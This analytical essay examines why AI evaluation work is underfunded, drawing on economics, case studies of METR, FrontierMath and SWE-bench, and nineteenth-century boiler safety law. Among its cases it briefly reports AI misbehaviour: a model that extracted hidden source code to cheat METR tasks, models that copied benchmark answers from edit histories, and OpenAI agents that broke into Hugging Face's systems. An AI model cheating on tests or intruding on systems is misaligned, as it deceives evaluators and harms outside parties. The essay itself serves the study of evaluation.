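The median ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated research is 2.345. A 1% increase in a firm's own research raises its output by 0.015%, while a 1% increase in research by its technological neighbours raises it by 0.231%. A 1% increase in research by its market rivals lowers its market value by 0.086%, and half of this fall is assumed to reflect lost output. An extra dollar of accumulated research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to total output and about 14 cents to the output of the firm that paid for it.

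The firm's return is therefore about 24% of the social return. In the 2013 study, the social return was 55.0% and the private return was 20.7%, so the firm's share was 38%. Much of the private return comes from taking business from competitors. In the later study, this market-rivalry term accounts for about 10 of the 13.6 percentage points, and the firm's own productivity accounts for only 3.5. Evaluation work that wins no customers from rivals might earn its owner closer to 6% of the social return.

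That last figure is a long extrapolation from the estimates. Lucking and colleagues describe their calculation as rough. It treats all firms as equal in size and equally connected, and their sample includes only firms that have applied for patents, whereas researchers usually publish a trial design in a paper rather than patent it. The results are good evidence that firms collect well under half the value of research in general, but weaker evidence about AI evaluation. The gap between private and social returns seems persistent, since neither return changed much between 1985 and 2015.

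Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates that £1 of research spending can generate between £5 and £20 in social value. A funder can't compare these totals with yearly rates of return or use them to work out what share of the value a firm keeps.

### Where the value of an AI test goes

Rivals copy test methods, as Arrow would expect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that AI safety research consists mostly of ideas and software, which spill over to other firms more easily than machines or buildings, and that the developer pays most of the cost up front. The problem is smaller when a firm gradually refines a technique it already uses in its products. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but this part of the argument is standard economics.

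A good test can also find a flaw that the firm would rather not know about. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $200 million of damage. The firm would bear $30 million of that damage through compensation and lost sales. Fixing the flaw would delay the release and cost the firm $60 million. On average, the test is worth 0.1 × (200 − 60) − 2 = $12 million to society but 0.1 × (30 − 60) − 2 = −$5 million to the firm. The firm would be better off without the test even if somebody else paid for it. If the firm could ignore the finding, it would lose only the price of the test, but employees, regulators or courts may not allow it to ignore a written warning.

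Outsiders may not believe a firm's good evaluation results. Suppose a hospital thinks 70% of models are safe enough for its purposes. A rigorous test passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones, so a pass should raise the hospital's confidence to about 92%. If the hospital suspects that half of all developers use tests that every model passes, a pass raises its confidence only to about 79%. A developer that pays for the rigorous test then gets less than half the increase in confidence it would have gotten without that suspicion. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give some grounds for the suspicion in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, where they write that a developer could design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

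Much of the benefit of safety testing goes to people who never buy the product. Trout observes that competition gives firms a strong reason to fix frequent faults that annoy customers, such as chatbots that invent company policies. They have much less reason to prevent a rare accident that kills people outside their market, since doing so brings in few sales. Liability adds some incentive, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more than this limit, because managers see falling behind a competitor as the more immediate danger.

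A test wears out as models improve or train on its questions. It then loses value for everybody, so wear does not by itself reduce the developer's share of that value. A short life can even increase the share. If rivals need three months to copy a set of questions, the developer has it to itself for a quarter of a one-year life, but for three-quarters of a four-month life. The developer loses out when it shares the questions and other firms' models train on them, because this wears out the test and only the developer pays to replace it.

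### A benchmark as a stock that depreciates

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper, build a formal model of this wear. They write a model's benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from training on the questions, for example), ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. Halving B doubles the noise. Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another, there is no bias, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The better model then comes out ahead about 86% of the time. If validity halves, it comes out ahead only about 70% of the time.

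Validity depends on how well the questions separate the leading models:

B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

Each question j has a weight ωⱼ, a difficulty θⱼ and an exposure zⱼ between 0 and 1, which measures how much models have seen the question or developers have optimised for it. The best models have capability c. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals capability, because leading models all answer much easier questions correctly and all fail much harder ones.

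Esposito and Zhang do not give φ a particular shape, so this example uses φ(x) = e^(−x²). If a benchmark has three equally weighted blocks of questions, of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, its validity is about 1.74 when capability is 2. When capability reaches 4, validity is about 0.39, and 95% of it comes from the hardest block. If that block is then half exposed, validity drops to about 0.20.

Somebody therefore has to keep adding questions. In the model, validity next year is

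(1 − δ)B + A

where δ is the fraction lost during the year and A is what new questions add. Suppose a benchmark's validity is equivalent to 100 good questions and it loses 40% a year. Replacing the loss takes 40 new questions, which cost $40,000 at $1,000 each. If models begin to improve faster, so that the loss rises to 60% and a sufficiently hard question costs $2,000, the yearly bill triples to $120,000.

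The second of those increases is central to the paper. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in a question's difficulty adds more to its cost than the last. Few people combine the specialist knowledge to write hard questions with the judgement to settle disputed answers and a good understanding of how AI models fail. They think ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred leading experts.

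The evidence comes from micro1, a commercial platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation tasks. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

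Difficult work evidently pays more on this platform, but the data come from one company and cover AI training as well as evaluation. They also don't measure how many more experts would take the work if pay rose, or how many are needed. High pay may even mean that private demand for hard questions is strong. The cost assumption could also fail if AI systems became good at drafting questions, or if evaluators took problems from real work instead of asking experts to invent them.

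In the model, publishing a benchmark's questions shortens their useful life. Publishing its procedures, such as who runs it, how experts write the questions and when old ones are retired, makes the benchmark's owner more accountable, which improves renewal. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the questions secret and making the procedures public. The recommendation is sensible, but its direction follows from their assumptions about which kind of publication helps and which harms.

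### From the captured share to the amount spent

Esposito and Zhang model appropriability as α, the fraction of a valid benchmark's value that its producer captures. The socially optimal investment maximises V − C, the value of validity minus the cost of investing in it, but the producer maximises αV − C. They assume that α lies between 0 and 1, and it follows directly that the producer invests too little. They list the actual value of α among the open questions.

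How much a firm spends depends heavily on α. Suppose spending x thousand dollars on a shared evaluation method creates value worth 100√x thousand dollars to everyone combined. The next dollar spent creates 50/√x dollars of value, which falls to one dollar at x = 2,500, so the best amount to spend is $2.5 million. A firm that captures a fifth of the value (α = 0.2) gains 10/√x dollars from the next dollar it spends. That falls to one dollar at x = 100, so the firm spends $100,000, or 4% of the best amount.

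With this formula, a firm that captures a share α of the value spends α squared of the best amount. At the captured shares in the 2019 and 2013 studies, 24% and 38%, it would spend about 6% and 14% of that amount. It would have to capture about 71% of the value to spend half. Society loses less than the spending figures suggest, because the first dollars do the most good. At $100,000 of spending, the method is worth $900,000 after costs, compared with $2.5 million at the best level of spending.

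The 4% figure also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With the logarithmic formula from the five-firm example, a firm that captures a fifth of the value spends a fifth of the best amount. If value grows with x^0.75 instead of the square root of x, the same firm spends less than 0.2% of the best amount. Nobody has measured this curve for evaluation research, so a funder could not work out the size of the shortage from an estimate of α alone.

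A single value of α can also be misleading. A firm may capture most of the benefit of the first $100,000 it spends, which goes to finding out whether its model is safe to release, but hardly any of the benefit of the next $100,000, which goes to making the result comparable with other firms' results. A funder needs to know the firm's share of the value that additional spending would create.

### What the firm gets back

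One objection to the underinvestment argument is that research teaches the people who do it. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in "Innovation and Learning" that a firm's own research builds its ability to recognise and use what others discover. Nelson also says that a firm often needs a command of the relevant science to compete in advancing a technology. A team that has run an uplift trial will notice if another laboratory's volunteers had too little practice, which a team that has only read about such trials may miss. Copying is therefore harder than Arrow's account suggests, and every developer has some reason to keep its own evaluation staff. But running a variation on a known trial may teach those staff nearly as much as inventing a new method, so developers have more reason to do competent in-house testing than to create new shared methods.

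Evaluations can also guide training. Delaney and colleagues note that testers often make a model more capable at the task being tested, for example by giving it software that helps it navigate the internet, and that the developer can learn from this how to build better products. The benefit is large for skills that customers want, and it gives the developer a reason to keep the work from its competitors.

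Firms may gain from writing the tests that regulators later adopt. Delaney and colleagues explain that a developer might prefer to do this work itself to shape the evaluations to its advantage. The resulting test can be harmless or even useful, since the developer knows technical details that outsiders don't, but it can also be easy. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to cover the second possibility, and find that a firm's incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the stakes attached to the scores. Choosing the questions can be enough to influence the benchmark, without altering any scoring rule.

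α can exceed 1 for a flattering benchmark. If a firm helps establish a test that emphasises its own model's strengths, the sales it wins from rivals may be worth far more than the little the public learns. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too many flattering benchmarks as well as too few independent ones.

Together, these motives could easily double the captured share in the square-root example, from a fifth to two-fifths. The firm would then spend $400,000 instead of $100,000, which is still only 16% of the best amount. Some firms may spend more because their owners or staff care about public safety for its own sake. Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis, partly because they expected commercial pressure to grow.

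### Which evaluations these motives favour

Delaney and colleagues also found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine were about safety evaluations, and 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, which also makes a model more helpful to customers. None dealt specifically with safety when several AI systems interact.

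These figures describe an earlier period of the industry, and they count papers rather than money. Firms had reasons to leave some work unpublished, and the count excludes research that they released in other forms. The authors' analysis of incentives may have aged better than the totals. Combined with the other arguments, it suggests roughly the following pattern:

| Evaluation work | What the firm gains | Likely supply without outside money |
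|---|---|---|
| Reliability on customers' everyday tasks | Sales and better training | Strong |
| Tests that regulators require | Permission to sell, and perhaps a say in the design | Plentiful, but possibly too easy |
| Comparisons on tasks where the firm's model is strongest | Publicity | More than the public needs |
| Tests for rare, severe harm to outsiders | Some protection for its reputation | Weak |
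| Research on whether a test predicts real harm | Better release decisions, which rivals can copy | Weak |
| New questions for a benchmark that all firms use | Little that its rivals don't also gain | Weak |
| Tests of how different firms' systems interact | Little, since it controls only one of the systems | Weak |

The predictions in the last column are based on firms' motives, and a firm with unusually public-spirited managers could depart from them. The clearest prediction concerns research on whether tests predict real harm. A good result helps every developer, and a bad one casts doubt on safety claims the firm has already made.

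Delaney and colleagues left safety evaluations off their list of the most neglected fields because they expected reputation and regulation to keep firms interested. They still thought it might be valuable for governments and philanthropists to support evaluation work, however much companies were doing, to guard against tests that are too easy to pass. For that purpose, a small programme that developers can't influence may be worth more than a larger one they help design.

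## Checking whether there is a shortage in practice

Publications, staffing figures and the condition of the best-known AI tests offer a way to check the predictions about which evaluation work firms neglect.

### What would count as evidence

The theory predicts that some valuable, feasible work in evaluation science goes undone because no single party gains enough to pay for it. Low spending alone does not show that firms under-provide this work, since a test may be cheap, or a better one might not change anybody's decision.

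Suppose checking a popular benchmark for faulty questions costs $500,000, and ten organisations would each gain $200,000 from a corrected version. The check is worth $2 million in total, but there is a public-goods shortage because none of the ten has a reason to pay for it alone. If one organisation stood to gain $600,000, it would pay and the other nine would benefit for free. The check would also go undone if nobody knew how to find the faults, or if the benchmark's owner let no one see the questions, and in those cases a grant would not help.

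The best evidence would be a list of sound proposals from competent teams that every funder turned down. Funders seldom publish such lists, so most available evidence is indirect.

### What firms and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of an AI model, it classed 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, out of a stated total of 9,439. That total is probably too high. The paper's breakdown lists 8,261 papers under "all generative AI", and adding the 1,178 safety papers gives exactly 9,439, so the total may count the safety papers twice. Safety papers make up about 12% of the stated total, or about 14% of 8,261.

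Strauss and colleagues attribute 1,527 papers to the companies and 3,578 to the universities, after splitting the credit for joint papers. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16%, compared with 12% for the universities), which is evidence against the idea that firms simply ignore safety. The companies concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

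The authors then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Six company papers dealt with effects on users' behaviour, and none in either group covered addiction to chatbots. The category closest to evaluation science, which covers disclosure, auditing and testing standards, contains 7 company papers and 15 university papers, less than 0.5% of each group's output.

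Universities don't sell AI models, so if commercial motives were the whole explanation, they should have done far more of this work than companies did. Universities may also have no one to pay for it, since they depend on grants. Strauss and colleagues also point to a shortage of data. Companies hold the records of how people use their products and keep them private because of lawsuits and competitors, so a bigger grant wouldn't give a university access to them.

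The keyword search also misses papers that use different words, and the count excludes system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests. A small share of papers may also be appropriate if the questions are easy or unimportant.

### What is known about spending

There seems to be no reliable total for spending in 2025 or 2026 on either developers' safety research or third-party evaluation. As a partial substitute, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers recorded under "Safety and Alignment" rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and transfers from other work. This was the largest absolute increase among OpenAI's major research areas.

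A growth rate does not measure how large the effort was to begin with. The category also includes both work on OpenAI's own models and work that others could use. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A firm that has just had an expensive accident has private reasons to spend more, so the increase is weak evidence about the supply of shared methods.

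Third-party evaluation is even harder to price. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under what METR (2026) calls an unpaid agreement. A survey of developers' payments to outside testers would record zero for that evaluation, even though the work had staff costs.

Expert opinion provides some evidence of a shortage. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government institutes. It says that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts and that AI auditing is "still immature". Its priorities include benchmarks that stay informative about the newest models, better documentation of tests, and evaluations that work even when models can tell they are being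 tested.

This is fair evidence that valuable work remains undone, though some contributors would benefit from more research funding. It is weaker evidence about why the work remains undone. For sexual-abuse imagery, Bengio and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and say the obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can strip out. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research funding would do little to get developers to use methods they already have.

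### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff produce it. They estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run an AI agent on the task six times, and fit a curve that can be written as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

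Fitting the curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than h. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more and only 5 take 16 hours or more. For 26 of those 31, METR estimated the human times rather than measuring them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

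A rough calculation shows why. If an agent truly succeeds on half of all very long tasks, a sample of five gives a success rate with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/5) ≈ 0.44

or 44 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to 10 points would take nearly 100 tasks. Extra runs on the same five would help less, because an agent often solves a given task every time or never. GPT-5 did one or the other on about two-thirds of the tasks near its own horizon.

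With so few long tasks, the statistical choices also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Noise in the human times might make the leading models' estimated horizons about 30% too high, although METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

More funding could pay for more long tasks. If METR wanted 100 tasks of 32 hours each, and paid three professionals $100 an hour to attempt every one, measuring the human completion times would cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The hourly rate is hypothetical, but a frontier developer could easily afford that much, and every developer would benefit. METR also says that its "limited capacity" leads it to skip some models. In early September it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. "Limited capacity" could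 refer to money or to staff, and a funder would have to ask METR which.

Speed was also a constraint. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that horizons double every four months. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours in eight months, and a team that needed those eight months to build 32-hour tasks would finish after the best models had passed that length.

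METR did extend its measurements, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America, METR added far longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. AI systems therefore don't yet seem able to replace the scarce experts in Esposito and Zhang's depreciation model.

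### When more tasks would not help

Some of METR's difficulties would remain with a much larger suite. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. METR could count a cheating run as a failure or treat it as no evidence either way, and the choice depends on what the test should measure.

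There is also a dispute about what the horizons mean outside the test. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures for October give this some support. Its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the ways of estimating human time differ. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Adding a hundred more clean tasks would make the horizon more precise but would not settle Naam's objection. Records of real work could help, but they belong to the developers.

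Access to such material depends on what each developer allows. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran five tasks. A METR time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so METR had little time for a second attempt. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

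METR's most ambitious project since September was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. In the five-firm example, a developer stops sharing when it loses enough from its rivals' gains. A larger grant to METR might have paid for more weeks on site, but it would not have changed Anthropic's incentive to withhold the evidence.

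### Errors in FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

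In June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in the old set and removed another 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors therefore affected 147 problems, or 42% of the set.

Lack of money explains little of this. If Epoch had paid for a second review of every problem, and those reviews had found errors at the earlier rate, they would have caught about 18 faulty problems instead of 147. The two counts may not use the same definition of an error, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Epoch lacked a good way to find the errors, and better AI models helped provide one. Confirming and repairing the errors still took expert time. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

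The benchmark is also an example of private supply. OpenAI helped fund it and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, which lets it keep more of the value of what it paid for. Other developers get a benchmark they did not have to fund, but their rival OpenAI has seen some of the questions.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, and developers widely adopted it. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI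 recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

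Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% means models were passing some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' edit histories. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, found the same problem. When Cursor blocked the histories and restricted internet access, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

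The audit was affordable. Its 1,430 reviews (five for each of 286 tasks) would cost $715,000 even at $500 each. OpenAI had a reason to pay for it alone, because it uses such scores in its own safety and release decisions. It resembles the organisation that gains $600,000 from a $500,000 check. A foundation that paid for the same audit a few months earlier might only have saved OpenAI the expense.

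Of all these cases, replacing SWE-bench Pro looks most like a public-goods shortage, though a single blog post is not enough evidence that nobody will pay for a replacement. The benchmark draws its tasks automatically from project histories, which is cheap but lets in the kind of faults that OpenAI found. OpenAI now hopes that "the wider evaluation community" will produce benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. It has internal benchmarks, but outsiders can't use those to compare firms. OpenAI wants a shared tool and would benefit greatly from it, but looks to others to supply it.

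### The case that firms already supply enough

Developers give away a good deal of evaluation work. They publish long system cards, and the one for Opus 5.5 included METR's findings. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified for anyone to use and later published evidence against two benchmarks it had promoted. Anthropic let outside researchers work on its premises for weeks. Companies such as Artificial Analysis and Cursor check benchmarks for commercial reasons, and nonprofits improve the shared tools. The Center for AI Safety, for example, describes contributing fixes to Harbor, a software framework for running benchmarks, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

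This refutes the claim that nobody provides shared evaluation work without public money. A funder should therefore expect some crowding out, especially in coding and mathematics, where high scores help to sell models. But a system card covers only one firm's product, and both OpenAI audits came after developers had been relying on the faulty scores. The gaps are mostly those expected from the analysis of motives: keeping shared tests up to date, making results comparable across firms, and finding out whether a test predicts what happens in real use. Lack of funding is a plausible reason that shared tests go out of date, but lack of data from inside the firms seems at least as important a barrier to finding out whether tests predict real use.

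### A checklist for finding the cause

Before paying for a piece of evaluation work, a funder can ask these questions. More than one may have the answer yes.

1. *Has a capable team named a price that nobody will pay, although the users together would gain more than that?* This is a public-goods shortage. A grant can fix it, provided that the team has to publish the results.
2. *Would more money mainly raise the pay of the same few experts?* This is a skills shortage. Training and fellowships add people, whereas a bigger project grant may only move them from one organisation to another.
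3. *Could the team start next week if a developer opened its model or its records?* This is an access shortage. It calls for a contract or a legal requirement, with terms on what the evaluator may publish.
4. *Do specialists disagree about what a good test would look like?* This is a knowledge shortage. Several small exploratory projects are a better purchase than one large test suite.
5. *Will models have outgrown the test by the time it is ready?* A single grant will then be wasted. The funder needs to pay for regular replacement, or for methods that last longer than the questions.
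6. *Does a good method already exist that developers don't use?* More research will not help. A standard, a purchasing condition or a law might.

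## What governments did about boilers, electrical units and fire hoses, 1830 to 1915

Older technologies offer some evidence of what decades of public funding for measurement can achieve, which AI evaluation is too new to provide. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers, electrical equipment and fire hoses all caused losses that better measurement or a common standard could have reduced. Governments paid for part of the remedy in each case, usually after long delays.

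### Why steamboat boilers burst

In 1824, a boiler on the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Members of the US House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure steamboat engines. The proposal died because they had virtually no information about engines or boilers and little time left in the session, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A ban might have targeted the wrong boats, since *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a congressional report of 1832 as evidence that low-pressure boilers had by then injured more people than high-pressure ones.

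In 1830, a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury to investigate. Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham paid the Franklin Institute, a six-year-old Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Historians generally consider his payment the first federal grant for scientific research.

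Boat owners had not paid for such a study themselves. Most boats belonged to small partnerships, and every rival could have used the results for free. The engineers who ran the boilers sometimes had only three months' training. They knew that explosions tended to follow low water but didn't know why.

Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the popular theories of why boilers exploded. One held that overheated water split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team showed that the water did not split. Another held that water pumped into a hot, nearly dry boiler would flash into steam at enormous pressure. The team found that the more water they injected, the further the pressure fell. They also blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that an explosion did not require a sudden rise in pressure.

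Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped. The crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure, so the water level dropped and the fire heated and weakened the metal it no longer covered.

The Treasury paid for the Franklin Institute's experiments but not for getting the results to the people who ran boilers. The institute published the first part of its report in 1836. Langlois and colleagues write that only 500 copies were available apart from the version in the institute's journal, and that few people on the rivers knew of it. More than a decade later, people who wanted to reform the steamboat law were still arguing about what caused explosions. In 1849, the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that contained long abstracts of the old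 one.

### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838, the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law gave them no criteria for passing or failing one. Inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

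The law of 1852 created the Steamboat Inspection Service, staffed by government-paid inspectors. Each year they tested every passenger boat's boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack without the violence of a steam explosion. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, so the highest test pressure was 165. Inspectors could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Owners had to install safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering.

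Langlois and colleagues estimate how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, which makes it possible to separate risk from traffic. The table below gives totals from their yearly figures. It starts in 1831 because the mileage estimate for 1830 repeats the one for 1828 and looks like a mistake.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
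|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Steamboat explosions rose from about 8 a year in the first period to 11 in the second, and a contemporary wrote in Scientific American that steamboat disasters were "constantly on the increase" until the law of 1852. But travel grew much faster than the number of explosions, so the risk per mile more than halved.

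The table seems to show that both laws worked, but the risk was falling anyway. To allow for this, Langlois and colleagues fit the equation

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b·(year) + c·ln(age of boats) + d·ln(people per boat) + k·L

where L is 1 from 1853 onward and 0 before. Their estimate of k is −1.049, and e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35, so explosions after the law ran about 65% below the level that the other terms predict. A similar term for the 1838 law never had a statistically significant effect.

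They also project later explosion rates from the trend up to 1851. At the actual mileage, the projected rates would have produced about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but 47 occurred. If the other 84 would each have killed 12 people, the average for those years, the law saved roughly 1,000 lives.

That figure probably overstates the law's effect. Better equipment came into wide use in the years just before 1852, including stronger boiler ends, clearer water gauges and an independent pump that kept working while the boat was docked. The gap between the projected and actual rates also shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, which suggests that the law partly brought forward improvements owners would have made later. On the other hand, the change was no longer significant when its start was moved back to 1848 or 1850, so the timing fits the law fairly well.

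Langlois and colleagues' results do not show that publicly funded research did more for safety than the rules did, although the paper suggests it may have. Their test for a break in 1850, just after the Patent Office circulated its 10,000 copies, found no clear change, but knowledge that spread slowly might not have produced a sudden one. The comparison between the two laws is more informative. Both came after the Franklin Institute's experiments, but only the second required inspectors to run a specific test and gave them an income that did not come from the people they inspected.

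Western boat owners supported the second law. They wanted the government to pay for inspections and license engineers. Langlois and colleagues offer two explanations for the licensing request. Owners may have wanted others to pay for training and selecting engineers. Or each owner may have been tempted to hire cheap, unqualified engineers as long as rivals did, in which case a rule binding all owners would leave them all better off.

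### Factory boilers and the ASME code

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. In 1866, a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut, which inspected the boilers it insured. Explosions continued, and the company's records for 1897 list 365 boiler explosions in the United States, an average of one a day.

In March 1905, a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. In 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules, which wrote detailed requirements for how manufacturers had to build boilers. Other states began to write their own, so a manufacturer that sold across state lines could face different rules in each state. This gave the industry a reason to want a single set of rules.

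The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional society, appointed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code. Its members came from universities and from firms that made, used and insured boilers. The society approved the first edition in 1915. The code had legal force only where a state or city adopted it.

The basic rule for a cylindrical boiler shell shows how much such a code depends on measurement:

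maximum pressure = (S × t × E)/(R × F)

S is the strength of the metal, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's strength, R is the radius, and F is a safety factor, usually 5. A typical steamboat boiler of the 1840s was 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick. If its iron tore at 45,000 pounds per square inch and its joints were 70% as strong as the plate, it would burst at about 375 pounds per square inch, and its working limit under the formula would be 75. The law of 1852 allowed up to 110. An inspector can apply the formula in a minute, but only because somebody has already measured S and E by testing plates and joints until they broke.

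Boiler explosions became much rarer in later decades, but it is hard to tell how much the code contributed. States adopted it at different times, insurers were already inspecting many boilers, steel improved, and factories replaced their own steam engines with electric motors powered by central stations. A raw count of explosions reflects all of these factors. Isolating the code's effect would require comparing explosions per boiler between states that adopted it early and states that adopted it late. The steamboat figures are stronger evidence because they at least allow for the growth in traffic.

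### Agreeing on the ohm

Faulty electrical measurements mostly led to bad bargains and lawsuits, and rarely to deaths. In the 1860s, engineers used competing units of electrical resistance. The German manufacturer Werner Siemens defined his by a column of mercury one metre long, while the British Association for the Advancement of Science promoted a unit about 5% larger. An international congress in Chicago settled values for the ohm, the volt and the other main units in 1893, and the US Congress wrote them into law the next year.

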